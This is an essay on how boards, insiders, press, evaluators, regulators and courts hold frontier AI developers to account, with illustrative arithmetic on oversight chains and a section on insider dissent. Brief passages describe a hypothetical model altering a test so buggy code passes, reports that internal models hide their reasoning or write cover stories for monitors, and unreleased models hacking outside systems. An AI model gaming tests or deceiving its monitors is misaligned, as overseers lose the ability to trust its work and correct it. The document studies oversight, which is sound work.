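# How institutions, the press and individuals hold frontier AI developers to account, and where the chain breaks

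## What accountability means and who can hold an AI developer to account

A handful of companies train the world's most capable AI systems, and no single authority oversees them. A loose collection of employees, company directors, journalists, campaigners, outside researchers, regulators and courts holds them in check, so far as anything does. Some who can see inside a company have no power over it and must rely on others who have power but see very little. Whether anyone stops a dangerous decision therefore depends on how fast information and pressure pass between them. Political scientists developed a vocabulary for such arrangements while studying ministers and public agencies, and it applies to AI companies with a few adjustments.

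### What counts as accountability

Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may then face consequences. This is narrower than the everyday sense of "accountability", which is mostly a word of praise and which Bovens compared to "a dustbin filled with good intentions". The forum is whoever receives the explanation, which could be a court, a parliament, a superior or even a single journalist.

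Much of this can be informal: a press conference can count, and so can the loss of a reputation. The consequences need not come from the forum itself. An ombudsman, for example, usually cannot punish a failing agency but can expose it to a parliament that can. Bovens does insist that some consequence be possible, because otherwise the actor is only providing information.

That is also why transparency is not enough for accountability. A company can publish a long report without any particular forum examining it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes risk reports and model descriptions that run to hundreds of pages. However, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) highlights its chief executive's admission that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Such documents start to contribute to accountability when someone entitled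 to an answer asks about the omissions.

Accountability also differs from responsibility. Bovens (2010), in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes accountability as a virtue, which is close to a sense of responsibility, from accountability as a mechanism by which others can call an actor to account. A company can have either without the other. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risks of AI depend heavily on the choices of the people who build it and the societies that govern it. A chief executive who acts on that belief is behaving responsibly, but the company is accountable only if somebody else can question its choices and impose consequences for bad ones.

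Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. It calls for internal controls on models, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and an independent board committee that receives all their reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems found (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though President Trump called it morally binding. It can still meet Bovens's definition without legal force, because a board committee is a forum and a board can dismiss a chief executive. But a company could adopt all four measures without explaining itself to anyone beyond its own directors and its auditor.

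Accountability in this sense means answering for past actions. It can still affect later decisions, because people who expect to be questioned adjust their plans. Bovens also describes ministers who must justify their position to a parliamentary committee before a European meeting, and who may have to change it if the committee is unconvinced. Being questioned before acting matters a great deal for AI companies, because some of their decisions are very hard to reverse.

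### The five links from a problem to a changed decision

Bovens's sequence begins with an actor giving an account. With AI the trouble often starts earlier, because somebody first has to notice that there is anything to account for. It helps to split the path into five links:

- Detection: someone notices a sign of a problem.
- Disclosure: the information reaches a forum.
- Verification: someone checks whether it is true.
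- Judgement: the forum decides whether the conduct is acceptable.
- Correction: the developer changes the decision.

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to let a new model take over part of its research in three weeks. An engineer reading test logs notices that the model, when told to repair a faulty program, altered the test so that the program appears to pass. She has detected a possible case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims or takes actions its developer did not intend. She discloses it in a memo to the board's safety committee. The committee cannot tell whether it was a fluke, so it asks an outside evaluator to verify the finding from the full logs. The evaluator finds the same behaviour in 30 of 1,000 runs. The directors then judge whether a 3% rate is tolerable in a model that will write code for training other models. They decide it is not, and the company corrects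 course by postponing the handover and retraining the model.

Any of these steps could have gone differently. The engineer might have been reading a different log. Her manager might have sat on the memo, or the evaluator might have received only a summary from the team whose launch was at stake. The directors might have accepted the risk, which would not by itself prove a breakdown, because a well-informed forum can reasonably disagree with the person who raised the alarm. The lead time, from the first sign to the moment the decision takes effect, was three weeks. If verification had taken four, a sound finding would have arrived after the model was already in use.

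In practice, the accountability chain can break in the middle. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that executives at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, brushed aside internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. By that account, people had detected a danger and told those in charge, but the chain broke at the judgement stage.

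Correction is also narrower than Bovens's "consequences". A fine imposed two years after a decision is a consequence, but it leaves the decision unchanged.

### Frontier developers and the decisions that matter

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. There is no official list, though some laws set a threshold based on the computing power a company uses in training. The accord gives a rough guide to the American companies. According to Basu, its signatories were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Nvidia, which is best known for selling AI chips. A second guide is the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all signatories of the accord, took part in that exercise. Both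 lists leave out other possible frontier developers, including Amazon, which has piloted risk assessments with METR, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

A consequential decision is one that is hard to reverse. Most decisions AI developers make in a week are reversible, but four kinds of consequential decision recur: releasing a model, using it inside the company, starting a training run, and handing research over to a model.

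A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, cannot recall the copies that people have downloaded. If it instead offers the model only through its own service, it can switch the model off but cannot undo what users have already done with it.

Internal deployment, a developer's use of its own model inside the company, may not be safer than public release. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, write that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" versions built to comply with any request. Developers can also give internal models permissions that no customer's chatbot would get, such as access to private code or the ability to launch training runs. Harm can therefore happen before a model is released. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills (2026), "Keeping a model internal doesn't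 make it safe." Her article, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reports that unreleased models were responsible for the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

A training run is a less obvious case because a company can stop one at any time, but it cannot easily undo the finished model. Once a powerful model exists, thieves may want it and the company has strong reasons to use it. Developers do sometimes delay training. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) covers one such decision, and *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) puts the delay at six weeks or more, from November 2026 to January.

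Handing research over to a model may be the hardest of the four to reverse. Fortune (2026) reports Anthropic's warning that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors without people driving each step, could make it much harder for humans to keep meaningful control. If a model with an undetected flaw has helped write the training code for the next two models, switching it off leaves that code in place, and someone has to work out which parts to distrust. The amount of work handed over is already large. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) relays OpenAI's figure that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI agent labour for every human workday.

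Anthropic has begun to treat this handover as a separate decision. It has promised, as an experiment, not to use a model that advances the frontier for research on improving future models during the first 14 days after training. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the wait hopelessly short, and Parekh notes that Amodei himself proposes 60 to 90 days for a future law. Because Anthropic set this limit for itself, the promise is an act of responsibility. It becomes part of an accountability relationship only if someone else can check whether the company waits the 14 days and object if it doesn't.

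### Who can hold a developer to account

Bovens lists five kinds of forum that public bodies face: political, legal, administrative, professional and social. AI companies face versions of most of them. Voters delegate power to a government and can demand an account of how it used that power. But apart from its investors, nobody outside an AI company delegated anything to it, so the public's claim to an explanation rests on being exposed to the results.

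Insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors with non-public knowledge, fit the scheme awkwardly because they seldom judge the company themselves. They give information to the forums that do. An insider who reports wrongdoing or danger to someone able to act on it is a whistleblower.

| Participant | What it can see | What it can compel | Whom it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders | Logs, test results and internal arguments, mostly those near their own work | Nothing; they can object, refuse, resign or report | Managers who will listen, or an outside forum able to act |
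| Boards | What management and auditors report, and what directors think to ask for | Dismissal of executives, a halt to a project | Management for information; whoever appoints the directors |
| Press | Public documents, leaks, interviews | Nothing; a story can damage a reputation | Insiders and court records; other forums to act on the story |
| Public and campaign groups | Released products, company publications, news | Nothing directly; they can vote, boycott, protest and lobby | Journalists and researchers for facts, legislators for action |
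| Outside evaluators and investigators | Released models, and whatever else a developer agrees to share | Nothing, unless a contract or a law provides for it | Developers for access to models and records |
| Regulators | Reports that a law requires, and voluntary briefings | Reports, and penalties within the limits of a statute | Developers for accurate reports, legislators for powers and money |
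| Courts | Evidence from the parties, including internal documents under a judge's order | Testimony, documents, damages, orders to stop | Someone with the right and the means to bring a case |

Boards come closest to having both information about a developer and power over it, but they see mostly what the managers they supervise choose to show them. Evaluators also depend on the companies they examine. METR acknowledges on its website that AI companies have provided it with access and tokens, the units companies use to measure model use. This support doesn't necessarily bias METR's findings, but a developer can end the scrutiny by declining to take part in the next evaluation.

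American regulators had limited power to compel developers in 2026. The presidential order of 2 June set up a federal review of frontier models before release, but PPC Land (2026) stresses that the review is voluntary. A month earlier, according to EY, several developers had voluntarily agreed to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a unit of the Commerce Department, early access to their models. State laws go further on the disclosure link but leave verification largely to trust. Kwon and Casper, writing in January, found that new statutes in California and New York require confidential summaries of the risks of internal use, but not the underlying test data, and provide no independent way to verify what a company reports.

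A developer that answers to many forums faces what Bovens calls the problem of many eyes, because each forum applies its own criteria. A court decides whether the company broke the law, while an evaluator may care only about what the model did. The forums also face a problem of many hands, since a decision to deploy a model can pass through research, security, legal and product teams, and an outsider may never learn who could have stopped it.

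### Why outsiders know so little

When a company releases a product, people outside the company produce evidence about it. Users complain, researchers run tests, reporters write stories and competitors look for weaknesses. Kwon and Casper observe that internal deployment produces none of these signals, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must give regulators detailed trial protocols and results before and during testing.

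The gap matters more when a developer's strongest models are internal. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than any they have made public. Developers have a commercial reason to keep such a lead for a while. In a post quoted by Liberty, Thibault Sottiaux, who runs OpenAI's coding product Codex, called the Astra model "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available" and said it had let the company bring some plans forward by six months.

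Most evidence of danger is also stored on the developer's computers: test results, incident records, and the models' chains of thought (the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before it answers). Even the developer may misread this evidence. Sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. An outsider who has only a summary of the evidence is in an even worse position to interpret it.

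Developers can give outsiders extensive access when they choose to. For the pilot that began in February 2026, METR received access to the participants' most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and to non-public information on how each company used and monitored AI. In September 2026, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing, employee-like access who check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. This is a real improvement on reading reports, though the company itself offered it. Developers also have decent reasons not to publish everything. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, weigh the risks and benefits of disclosure and envisage private reports to regulators as well as public documents.

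The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would go much further and bar a developer from using any model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for 90 days. Outsiders could then test the model themselves. But the rule would push companies to release models, which is hard to reverse, and many of the employees in Mills's reporting no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely.

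## How a network of overseers works compared with a single authority

No participant outside an AI company can handle every step from detecting a problem to correcting it. One remedy would be a single authority over frontier developers, with its own inspectors and the power to stop a project. The alternative is to leave the work divided and connect the people who do it. Political scientists have argued over this choice for decades, mostly about ministries and public agencies.

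### A chain of command

In a hierarchy, every official answers to the one above. Mulgan's *Accountability in Multi-level Governance* gives parliamentary government as the classic example. Civil servants answer to their superiors and eventually to a minister, who answers to parliament and the voters. If a junior official makes a mistake, the minister still has to explain it and put it right. Auditors, ombudsmen and journalists also ask questions. They cannot impose a remedy, but ministers take them seriously because somebody higher up might act on what they find.

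An AI licensing agency built this way would send inspectors to read test logs, and its director could forbid a training run. If the agency allowed a dangerous run, the public would know whom to blame.

But somebody also has to check the agency. Braithwaite (2006), in *Accountability and Responsibility Through Restorative Justice*, calls this an infinite regress, because the only cure for a corrupt guardian is a higher guardian, who may also be corrupt. Bendor and Swistak, in *On Accountability and Hierarchy*, make the same point about incompetence. An outside agency can repair a failing bureaucracy, but nothing in the hierarchy can repair the outside agency. They conclude that only democratic controls can do that.

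Braithwaite proposes arranging the guardians in a circle so that each can check all the others. A prosecutor who abuses power might then face a court, the media or a human rights group. He adds that the circle needs an outside check, because people who deliberate face to face are prone to groupthink.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Any overseer, alone or in a network, has to decide whether to look for problems or wait to hear about them. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) gave these approaches the names that political scientists still use. In "police-patrol" oversight, the US Congress inspects government agencies on its own initiative. In "fire-alarm" oversight, it relies on procedures that let affected people complain, and investigates an agency when they do.

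In *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, Cameron and Gordon (2021) explain that fire alarms, or complaints from outsiders, appealed to McCubbins and Schwartz because other people do the work of watching. A legislature that looks idle may therefore be supervising quite well, and officials may behave better because they expect complaints.

For an AI developer, a patrol might be an inspector who reads a random sample of test logs every month, and an alarm might be a protected channel through which an engineer can reach a regulator. The inspector draws a salary even in months when the logs show no problems, while the channel costs little until someone uses it. But an alarm works only if someone is in a position to notice a problem, and when a company uses a model internally, nearly everyone who could report one is on its payroll.

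Fire-alarm oversight also tends to come late. Brookings' *Congressional Oversight* (2016) describes it as what Congress does when something goes badly wrong and usually makes headlines. That may be good enough for a wasteful spending programme, which Congress can cut the following year, but it is a poor way to supervise the release of model weights, because people will have downloaded them before the headlines appear.

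Somebody then has to respond. Hall and Miler (2008) observe that procedures for controlling agencies sometimes depend on individual legislators stepping in, but that scholars knew much less about why legislators decide to do so than about the procedures themselves. Stepping in may not achieve much. *Efficacy of Congressional Oversight* (Ban and Hill, 2025) estimates how congressional hearings affect improper payments, the money that agencies wrongly pay to contractors and clients. The payments fell after hearings, but only slightly relative to the size of the problem.

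### Overseers with nobody in charge

Harlow and Rawlings (2006), in *Promoting Accountability in Multi-Level Governance*, studied the European Union, where power is split between European and national institutions and a single chain of command fits badly. Using the EU's courts and ombudsman as cases, they suggested that less hierarchical "accountability networks" were emerging. Each body in such a network specialises in one method of holding others to account. The bodies depend on one another, and shared professional expertise and ethos strengthen their relationship.

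The overseers of AI companies depend on one another, but they have no common ethos. A reporter wants to publish a document, a court may want it sealed, and an evaluator may prefer to keep quiet so that the developer invites it back.

Mulgan shows what can go wrong when no single authority is in charge. After the 2008 financial crisis, Australia's federal government paid for a home insulation programme, while the states and territories were responsible for safety inspection. When the programme ran into trouble, the opposition and the press targeted the federal minister. The government abruptly ended the programme and put another minister in charge of it. State and territory officials largely avoided being held to account, and the federal auditor-general pointed out that he had no power to investigate them.

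In that case several governments shared the work under scrutiny. AI overseers instead share the job of scrutinizing, but they face a similar temptation to leave responsibility to one another. A regulator can assume that the outside evaluator has checked a model, and the evaluator can say that it agreed to test only for cyberattacks.

Mulgan also finds advantages in divided government. Because Australia has two sets of ministers and two sets of information laws, environmental groups could question both the Queensland and federal governments about the same development projects. Networks also tend to leak more than closed hierarchies. He still thinks hierarchies are, on balance, more accountable, but warns that they can deny responsibility and suppress evidence.

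### A seat for the public

*Responsive Regulation* (Ayres and Braithwaite, 1992) proposes keeping the regulator and adding a third party, because the conditions that favour cooperation between a regulator and a company also favour corruption and capture, in which the regulator comes to serve the industry. A regulator and a company that deal with each other repeatedly have good reason to cooperate, since each can punish bad faith next time. An earlier study of 96 Australian agencies found more cooperation where an agency regulated few companies in a single industry, kept sending them the same inspectors and hired many of those inspectors from the industry. AI regulation would have most of these conditions from the start, since there are only a handful of companies and few experts who have never worked for one.

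Rotating inspectors or tying them to a rulebook would make capture harder, but it would also make useful cooperation harder. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed "tripartism" instead, which gives a public-interest group three rights:

- access, for the group and all its members, to everything the regulator can see;
- a seat at the table when the regulator and the company make a deal;
- the same standing as the regulator to sue or prosecute.

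Workplace safety is their simplest example. An elected union representative accompanies the inspector, attends the meeting at the end of the visit and receives the report. If the inspector declines to shut down a dangerous machine, the representative can pursue the case. Most Australian states had moved in this direction by the time the book appeared.

A company can capture the public-interest group too. Ayres and Braithwaite's solution is "contestable guardianship", in which rival groups, and rival leaders within each group, are ready to take the seat from anyone who is captured. *Self-interest and responsive regulation*, a published critique, objects that Ayres and Braithwaite underestimate how subtly interest groups exert influence.

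Contestability requires ordinary members to see what their representative agreed to. AI makes this harder because a developer's files may include instructions for defeating its safeguards or details that would help someone steal a model. A small vetted team could read such files safely, but the members would then have to take that team's word for what was in them, which is the problem contestability was meant to solve.

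### The accountability ecosystem

Some writers prefer the term "ecosystem". Halloran's *Strengthening Accountability Ecosystems* uses it to mean all the formal and informal actors, processes and relationships that affect whether a government answers for its conduct, including those that obstruct accountability. Halloran wrote it for funders who had assumed that transparency and public participation would together produce accountability. Many of their projects had disappointing results, partly because governments copied the outward form of good institutions while the people with power behaved as before.

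He recommends starting with a map of who has power and who resists scrutiny. Campaigners can then combine tactics such as lawsuits, press coverage and information requests, and work with reformers inside and outside the state. For AI, this would mean identifying who inside a company wants a warning to reach the board and which executive does not.

Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, apply the idea to AI and argue that no single mechanism is enough. They would spread accountability along the supply chain, from frontier developers through the firms that build on their models to the final users. For example, a hospital software firm could demand test results in its contract with a developer and have an independent auditor check them. They also want continuous monitoring after release, because models that pass controlled tests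 can behave unpredictably in use. This approach suits commercial products well but does much less for a model that the developer keeps to itself, because there are no buyers to demand anything.

*AI Needs Accountability. We Can't Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (Just Security, 2026), by a founding member of Meta's Oversight Board, makes the related proposal that independent boards, civil-society watchdogs, academic laboratories and "user councils" should act together as a counterweight to both companies and states. Its working model is the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about posts on its platforms. The board's rulings on individual cases bind Meta, and it made the company restore an anti-scam video that Taiwanese authorities had posted. The board's wider recommendations are not binding, and Meta is its only funder.

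But many decisions about frontier models are hard to reverse, unlike a decision to take down a video. The author accepts that a body that reacts only after harm would be too slow for AI, and asks for it to have a mandate to anticipate risks.

Cohen and Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, focus more on whether outsiders can challenge a company than on whether the company consults them. As an example of consultation, Anthropic recruited 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for its Claude models. In such exercises, the company usually chooses the questions and decides what to do with the answers. Cohen and Suzor argue that a real challenge requires that people can organise, that powers are separated, and that information does not come only from the company.

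### What the arithmetic shows

A simple calculation helps show why connections matter. The probabilities below are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often each link holds.

If each of the five links (detection, disclosure, verification, judgement and correction) holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, a single route through all five succeeds only about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

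Adding a second route, with its own five participants and no contact with the first, raises the probability that at least one route succeeds to 1 − (1 − 0.33)², or about 0.55. But keeping the routes separate wastes working participants. If the reporter on one route drops the story and the evaluator on the other is too busy, both routes fail, even though the first still has a working evaluator and the second a working reporter.

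If the same ten people are paired so that the two at each link can stand in for each other, a link fails only when both of them fail. Each link then holds with probability 1 − 0.2² = 0.96, and the whole five-link chain holds with probability 0.96^5, or about 0.82. There are now 32 possible paths through the chain instead of two.

| Arrangement | Participants | Chance of correction |
|---|---|---|
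| One route | 5 | 0.33 |
| Two separate routes | 10 | 0.55 |
| Four separate routes | 20 | 0.80 |
| Two interchangeable participants at every link | 10 | 0.82 |

Ten connected participants do slightly better than twenty working through separate routes. Founding another watchdog may therefore help less than connecting existing participants, for example by having a regulator agree to accept evidence from any insider, or by writing a contract that lets a second evaluator use the first one's access.

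### When every route needs the same thing

The benefit shrinks quickly if the routes share a link. Suppose every route depends on one disclosure by the developer, which happens with probability 0.3, and each of the other four links still holds with probability 0.8. One route now succeeds about 12% of the time and two routes about 20%. Ten routes succeed just under 30% of the time, and adding more cannot raise the rate above 30%. Doubling the chance of disclosure to 0.6 would double all of these rates.

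Overseers often depend on the same party to correct a problem, too. Journalists, evaluators and campaigners can all press for a delay, but in most cases only the developer can postpone the launch. More critics help only if they change the developer's mind or persuade someone who can force it to delay.

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault disables several safeguards at once because they all depend on the same thing. An employee, an outside evaluator and a regulator who each check a model separately may all reach the same wrong conclusion if they read the same log and the model has written a misleading account of its reasoning in it.

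Even a moderate amount of shared failure makes the chain much less reliable. If the ten interchangeable participants each still fail 20% of the time, but half of those failures come from a cause that disables both members of a pair, each link holds with probability 0.89 instead of 0.96. The chain then succeeds 55% of the time, no better than two routes with no connections between them.

Dependence between successive links can instead help a route succeed. A shocking enough discovery is easier to notice, leak, confirm and act on, so a route may do better than 0.33 in a flagrant case, and independent checks are worth the most in ambiguous cases.

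### Biased and false alarms

Real alarms can be dishonest or mistaken, though the discussion so far has assumed otherwise. Cameron and Gordon devote much of their analysis to the "sentinels" who sound them. A sentinel with a grievance may report only the errors that hurt them, just as students complain only about grades that are too low. Sentinels with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the overseer stops listening.

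Cameron and Gordon find that electoral challengers, who have every reason to expose an incumbent, can give voters very useful information, but only if voters can check it with almost no effort. Otherwise the incumbent can dismiss the charge as fake. A rival AI company is in much the same position. It has the expertise and motive to find faults in a competitor's model, but few people will believe its claims without evidence that others can reproduce.

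More sentinels also produce more false alarms. Suppose, as an illustration, that 50 of 1,000 decisions are dangerous and a sentinel objects to 80% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones.

| Rule for opening an investigation | Dangerous decisions caught (of 50) | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentinel objects | 40 | 95 | 30% |
| Either of two sentinels objects | 48 | about 180 | 21% |
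| Both of two sentinels object | 32 | about 10 | 77% |

The second sentinel catches eight more dangerous decisions but raises about 85 more false alarms. Requiring both to object nearly eliminates the false alarms but misses 18 dangerous decisions. No rule is best in every case. A forum might reasonably open a quick inquiry on a single objection and demand stronger evidence before it stops a project. Either way, someone has to fund enough verification to keep up with the alarms.

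### The time condition

A chain in which every link holds can still fail by being slow. For a network to stop a decision before it takes effect, the delays at the five links must add up to less than the lead time:

detection + disclosure + verification + judgement + correction < lead time

Suppose the first sign of a problem appears 21 days before a launch. Someone notices it after two days and takes four more to get it to a forum. Verification takes seven days, judgement five and correction two. The total is 20 days, which leaves one to spare.

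Suppose the first evaluator spends five days negotiating access and then withdraws. A second evaluator takes over and finishes the work in the planned seven days, but the correction arrives on day 25, four days after the launch. This case would count as a success in the earlier figure of 0.82. When there is a deadline, two participants are interchangeable only if both start at the same time or the substitute can take over almost immediately.

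Shared access, agreed formats for evidence and having the overseer in the room all save time at the handovers. Braithwaite cites a survey by Declan Roche of 25 restorative justice programmes, in which offenders meet their victims and others affected by the crime. Roche found that, in practice, accountability came more from participants questioning one another than from the prosecutors and courts above them, partly because participants could challenge a bad excuse on the spot. An evaluator who attends a launch meeting could do the same. However, an executive with billions of dollars at stake may be harder to sway than an offender whose mother is present.

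### The case against networks

A developer with many overseers may get contradictory demands. Jonathan Koppell, a scholar of public administration, used the term "multiple accountabilities disorder" for the condition of an organisation that tries to satisfy incompatible ideas of what it should answer for and ends up satisfying none. After an incident, a campaign group might want an AI company to publish a full report while a security agency wants it kept secret, and a court might forbid anyone to alter the system involved while engineers are trying to fix it.

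Bovens, Schillemans and 't Hart (2008), in *Does Public Accountability Work?*, describe a broader "accountability overload". It threatens when overseers:

- take up an extraordinary amount of an organisation's time and energy;
- apply many criteria that contradict one another;
- set standards far beyond the good practice of that organisation and comparable ones;
- use measures that invite people to game them or lose sight of the real goal.

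Some scholars worry about an "accountability trap", in which officials get better at passing assessments without getting better at their jobs. If five evaluators each publish a safety score, an AI company could assign its best safety researchers to raising those scores and leave nobody to investigate strange behaviour that no test covers.

Complaints about overload often come from the people under scrutiny, who have an interest in making them. Bovens and colleagues note that irritation may simply mean the oversight is having an effect, but they also find independent scholars making some of the same criticisms. They add that too little accountability has historically been the bigger worry. Overseers could reduce the burden by accepting a common incident report and agreeing in advance whose order prevails in an emergency.

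Overseers may also wait for each other. Suppose a regulator working alone would act on a warning with probability 0.8. If a second regulator is also watching, each relaxes and acts with probability only 0.5. The chance that at least one acts then falls to 0.75. The remedy is to add a little hierarchy to the network by naming one body that must respond by a fixed date and letting the others step in if it doesn't.

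The hardest objection to a network of overseers is that it lacks legitimacy, because nobody elected the evaluators, reporters or campaigners. An article in Just Security calls for oversight that is "answerable only to the public interest", but Cohen and Suzor point out that almost everyone claims to serve the public interest and that there is no agreement on what it requires. O'Donnell (1998), writing about new democracies, warned that media coverage and public demands may produce only disaffection if no state agency has the authority to investigate and impose sanctions. Unelected overseers can fairly claim a right to find facts and raise objections, but a decision to forbid a technology to everyone needs to come from a legislature or a body it has authorized.

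### The case against a single authority

These objections may favour one strong agency, which would have a legal mandate and could issue a single set of demands. But to match the illustrative network's 0.82, that agency would have to perform each of the five links with probability 0.96 on its own.

A single authority would probably struggle first to get information. The Roosevelt Institute's *Rethinking Regulation* (2016) identifies policymakers' growing reliance on industry for data and cooperation as a weakness that sophisticated interest groups can exploit. An AI agency would need the developers' logs, and probably their former staff to interpret them. Even an honest, well-funded agency could learn about a new danger months after the engineers who discovered it.

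Capture would be worse, because it could disable all five links together. If an otherwise excellent agency has a 20% chance of being captured, its success rate falls from 0.82 to about 0.65, and hiring more inspectors would not reduce that risk. An agency can also follow the wishes of the government in power. According to the article in Just Security, the US Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company resisted some military uses of its models, which some commentators saw as political retaliation. A single authority with power over every training run could punish a developer in the same way, with no other overseer to object.

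A network that includes a central authority is probably better than either alone. Somebody has to be able to order a halt, and only the state can give an agency that power over an unwilling company. But insiders should be able to take their evidence elsewhere if the agency ignores them, and outside evaluators should not need the agency's permission to publish. Ayres and Braithwaite's third right, which lets another group bring the case itself if the regulator refuses to act, matters most here.

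## Individual conscience inside AI companies

With or without a central authority, someone inside an AI company usually has to notice a danger first and decide to act on it. That person may be a researcher several levels below anyone who can stop a launch, with friends on the team and real doubts about whether she is right. Whether her concern reaches anyone else depends partly on how the company divides its work and partly on what she thinks would happen if she objected or left.

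### The problem of many hands

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described what he called the problem of many hands in government. So many officials contribute to a policy, in so many ways, that it is hard even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Bovens (2005), in *Public Accountability*, adds that the people involved keep changing. New members of a committee adopt its habits, add a few ideas and often leave before anyone finds out whether the ideas worked.

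An AI model also passes through many teams before its launch. If it later breaks into another company's computers, everyone involved can truthfully say that somebody else controlled a crucial step.

Bovens's *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998) compares the ways an outside forum can assign responsibility within an organisation, and the later chapter summarizes them. If the forum holds the whole organisation responsible, it doesn't have to work out who did what, but the penalty may come too late or hurt innocent employees, and outside rules tend to lose out to the organisation's other goals. The forum can hold the person at the top responsible, but that person often gets information late or incomplete. Blaming every member equally is simple but unfair, since a statistician who processed figures is less guilty than the director who ordered secret accounts.

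Individual responsibility, in which each person answers for their own contribution, avoids these problems. It can also work before any harm occurs, because an engineer who feels answerable for her part can refuse to do it. But employees need a real chance to make up their own minds and act. Bovens warns that hierarchy, groupthink and peer pressure can take that chance away, so he wants employees to have ways to leave or speak up, including whistleblowing provisions.

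### Exit, voice and loyalty

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, analyses how customers and members respond when an organisation gets worse. They can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives their complaints more time to work. But a complaint carries more weight when the person making it might leave, because managers can easily ignore a researcher who they know will never resign.

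Exit can also weaken voice. When a state school declines, the parents who care most about education tend to move their children first, so the school loses the people who would have fought hardest to improve it. Hirschman also saw how members of an organisation capable of great harm can become trapped in it. They may stay to prevent the worst, and their presence seems more necessary as the organisation becomes more dangerous.

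Quitting in public combines exit with voice. A safety researcher who leaves a frontier developer gives up perhaps the best chance to work on the problem they care about most. For that reason, Lawfare argued that a group of departures from OpenAI in 2024 "should themselves constitute alarm bells". It conceded that those who left might not have believed their own warnings, or that the company might have had good reason to think it no longer needed their team.

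### What experiments show about dissent

Hirschman describes members who weigh up their options. Social psychologists have studied what people do in the moment, when an authority or a group is pressuring them.

In the early 1960s Stanley Milgram, a psychologist at Yale, told volunteers to give a man an electric shock every time he made a mistake in a memory test. The switches went up in 15-volt steps to 450 volts, and an experimenter told anyone who hesitated to continue. The man was acting and felt no shocks. In the version that researchers usually treat as the baseline, 26 of 40 volunteers (65%) continued to 450 volts. In a later variation, two more actors shared the volunteer's task. One refused to go on at 150 volts and the other at 210, and only 4 of 40 volunteers (10%) continued to the end. Most of those who refused said afterwards they would have stopped anyway, but many of them were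 probably wrong, because only 14 of 40 had stopped in the baseline.

Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s tested whether people would conform to a group without being ordered to. A student sat with other students, all secretly working for Asch, and said which of three lines matched a fourth. In 12 of the 18 rounds, the others all gave the same wrong answer. The real subjects went along with them about 37% of the time in those rounds, though people who judged the lines alone almost never made a mistake. When one member of the group gave the right answer, the error rate fell by about three quarters.

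Asch also tried taking the ally away. When the ally joined the majority partway through, subjects then conformed about as much as if they had never had one. Their errors rose less if he left the room for an appointment. This hints that a colleague who resigns may do more for other people's independence than one who stays and gives in.

But Asch's experiment was very different from work at an AI company. His volunteers spent an hour or so matching lines among strangers. AI researchers have more to lose, including their careers, but they also have months to think, can examine the evidence and can talk to people they trust, which should make independent judgement easier. Asch's volunteers could also see the right answer, whereas well-informed people disagree about how dangerous a given model is, so deferring to experienced colleagues may be quite reasonable.

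One dissenter may not be enough to lead others to refuse. In 2009 Jerry Burger published a partial replication of Milgram's work that stopped at 150 volts for ethical reasons. After seeing one other person refuse, 63% of volunteers were still willing to go on, compared with 70% in his baseline, a difference too small to mean much in groups of 30 and 40. The experiments make it plausible that open dissent, especially by several people, makes it easier for others to object, but they are not a basis for predicting how many employees of an AI company would refuse an assignment.

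### "Someone worse would replace me"

One argument for employees to stay despite doubts about their work is that someone worse would replace them. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist with a family, who is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he declines, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Judged only by the consequences, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning left out George's integrity, because it treats what George does and what another man would do in his place as morally the same.

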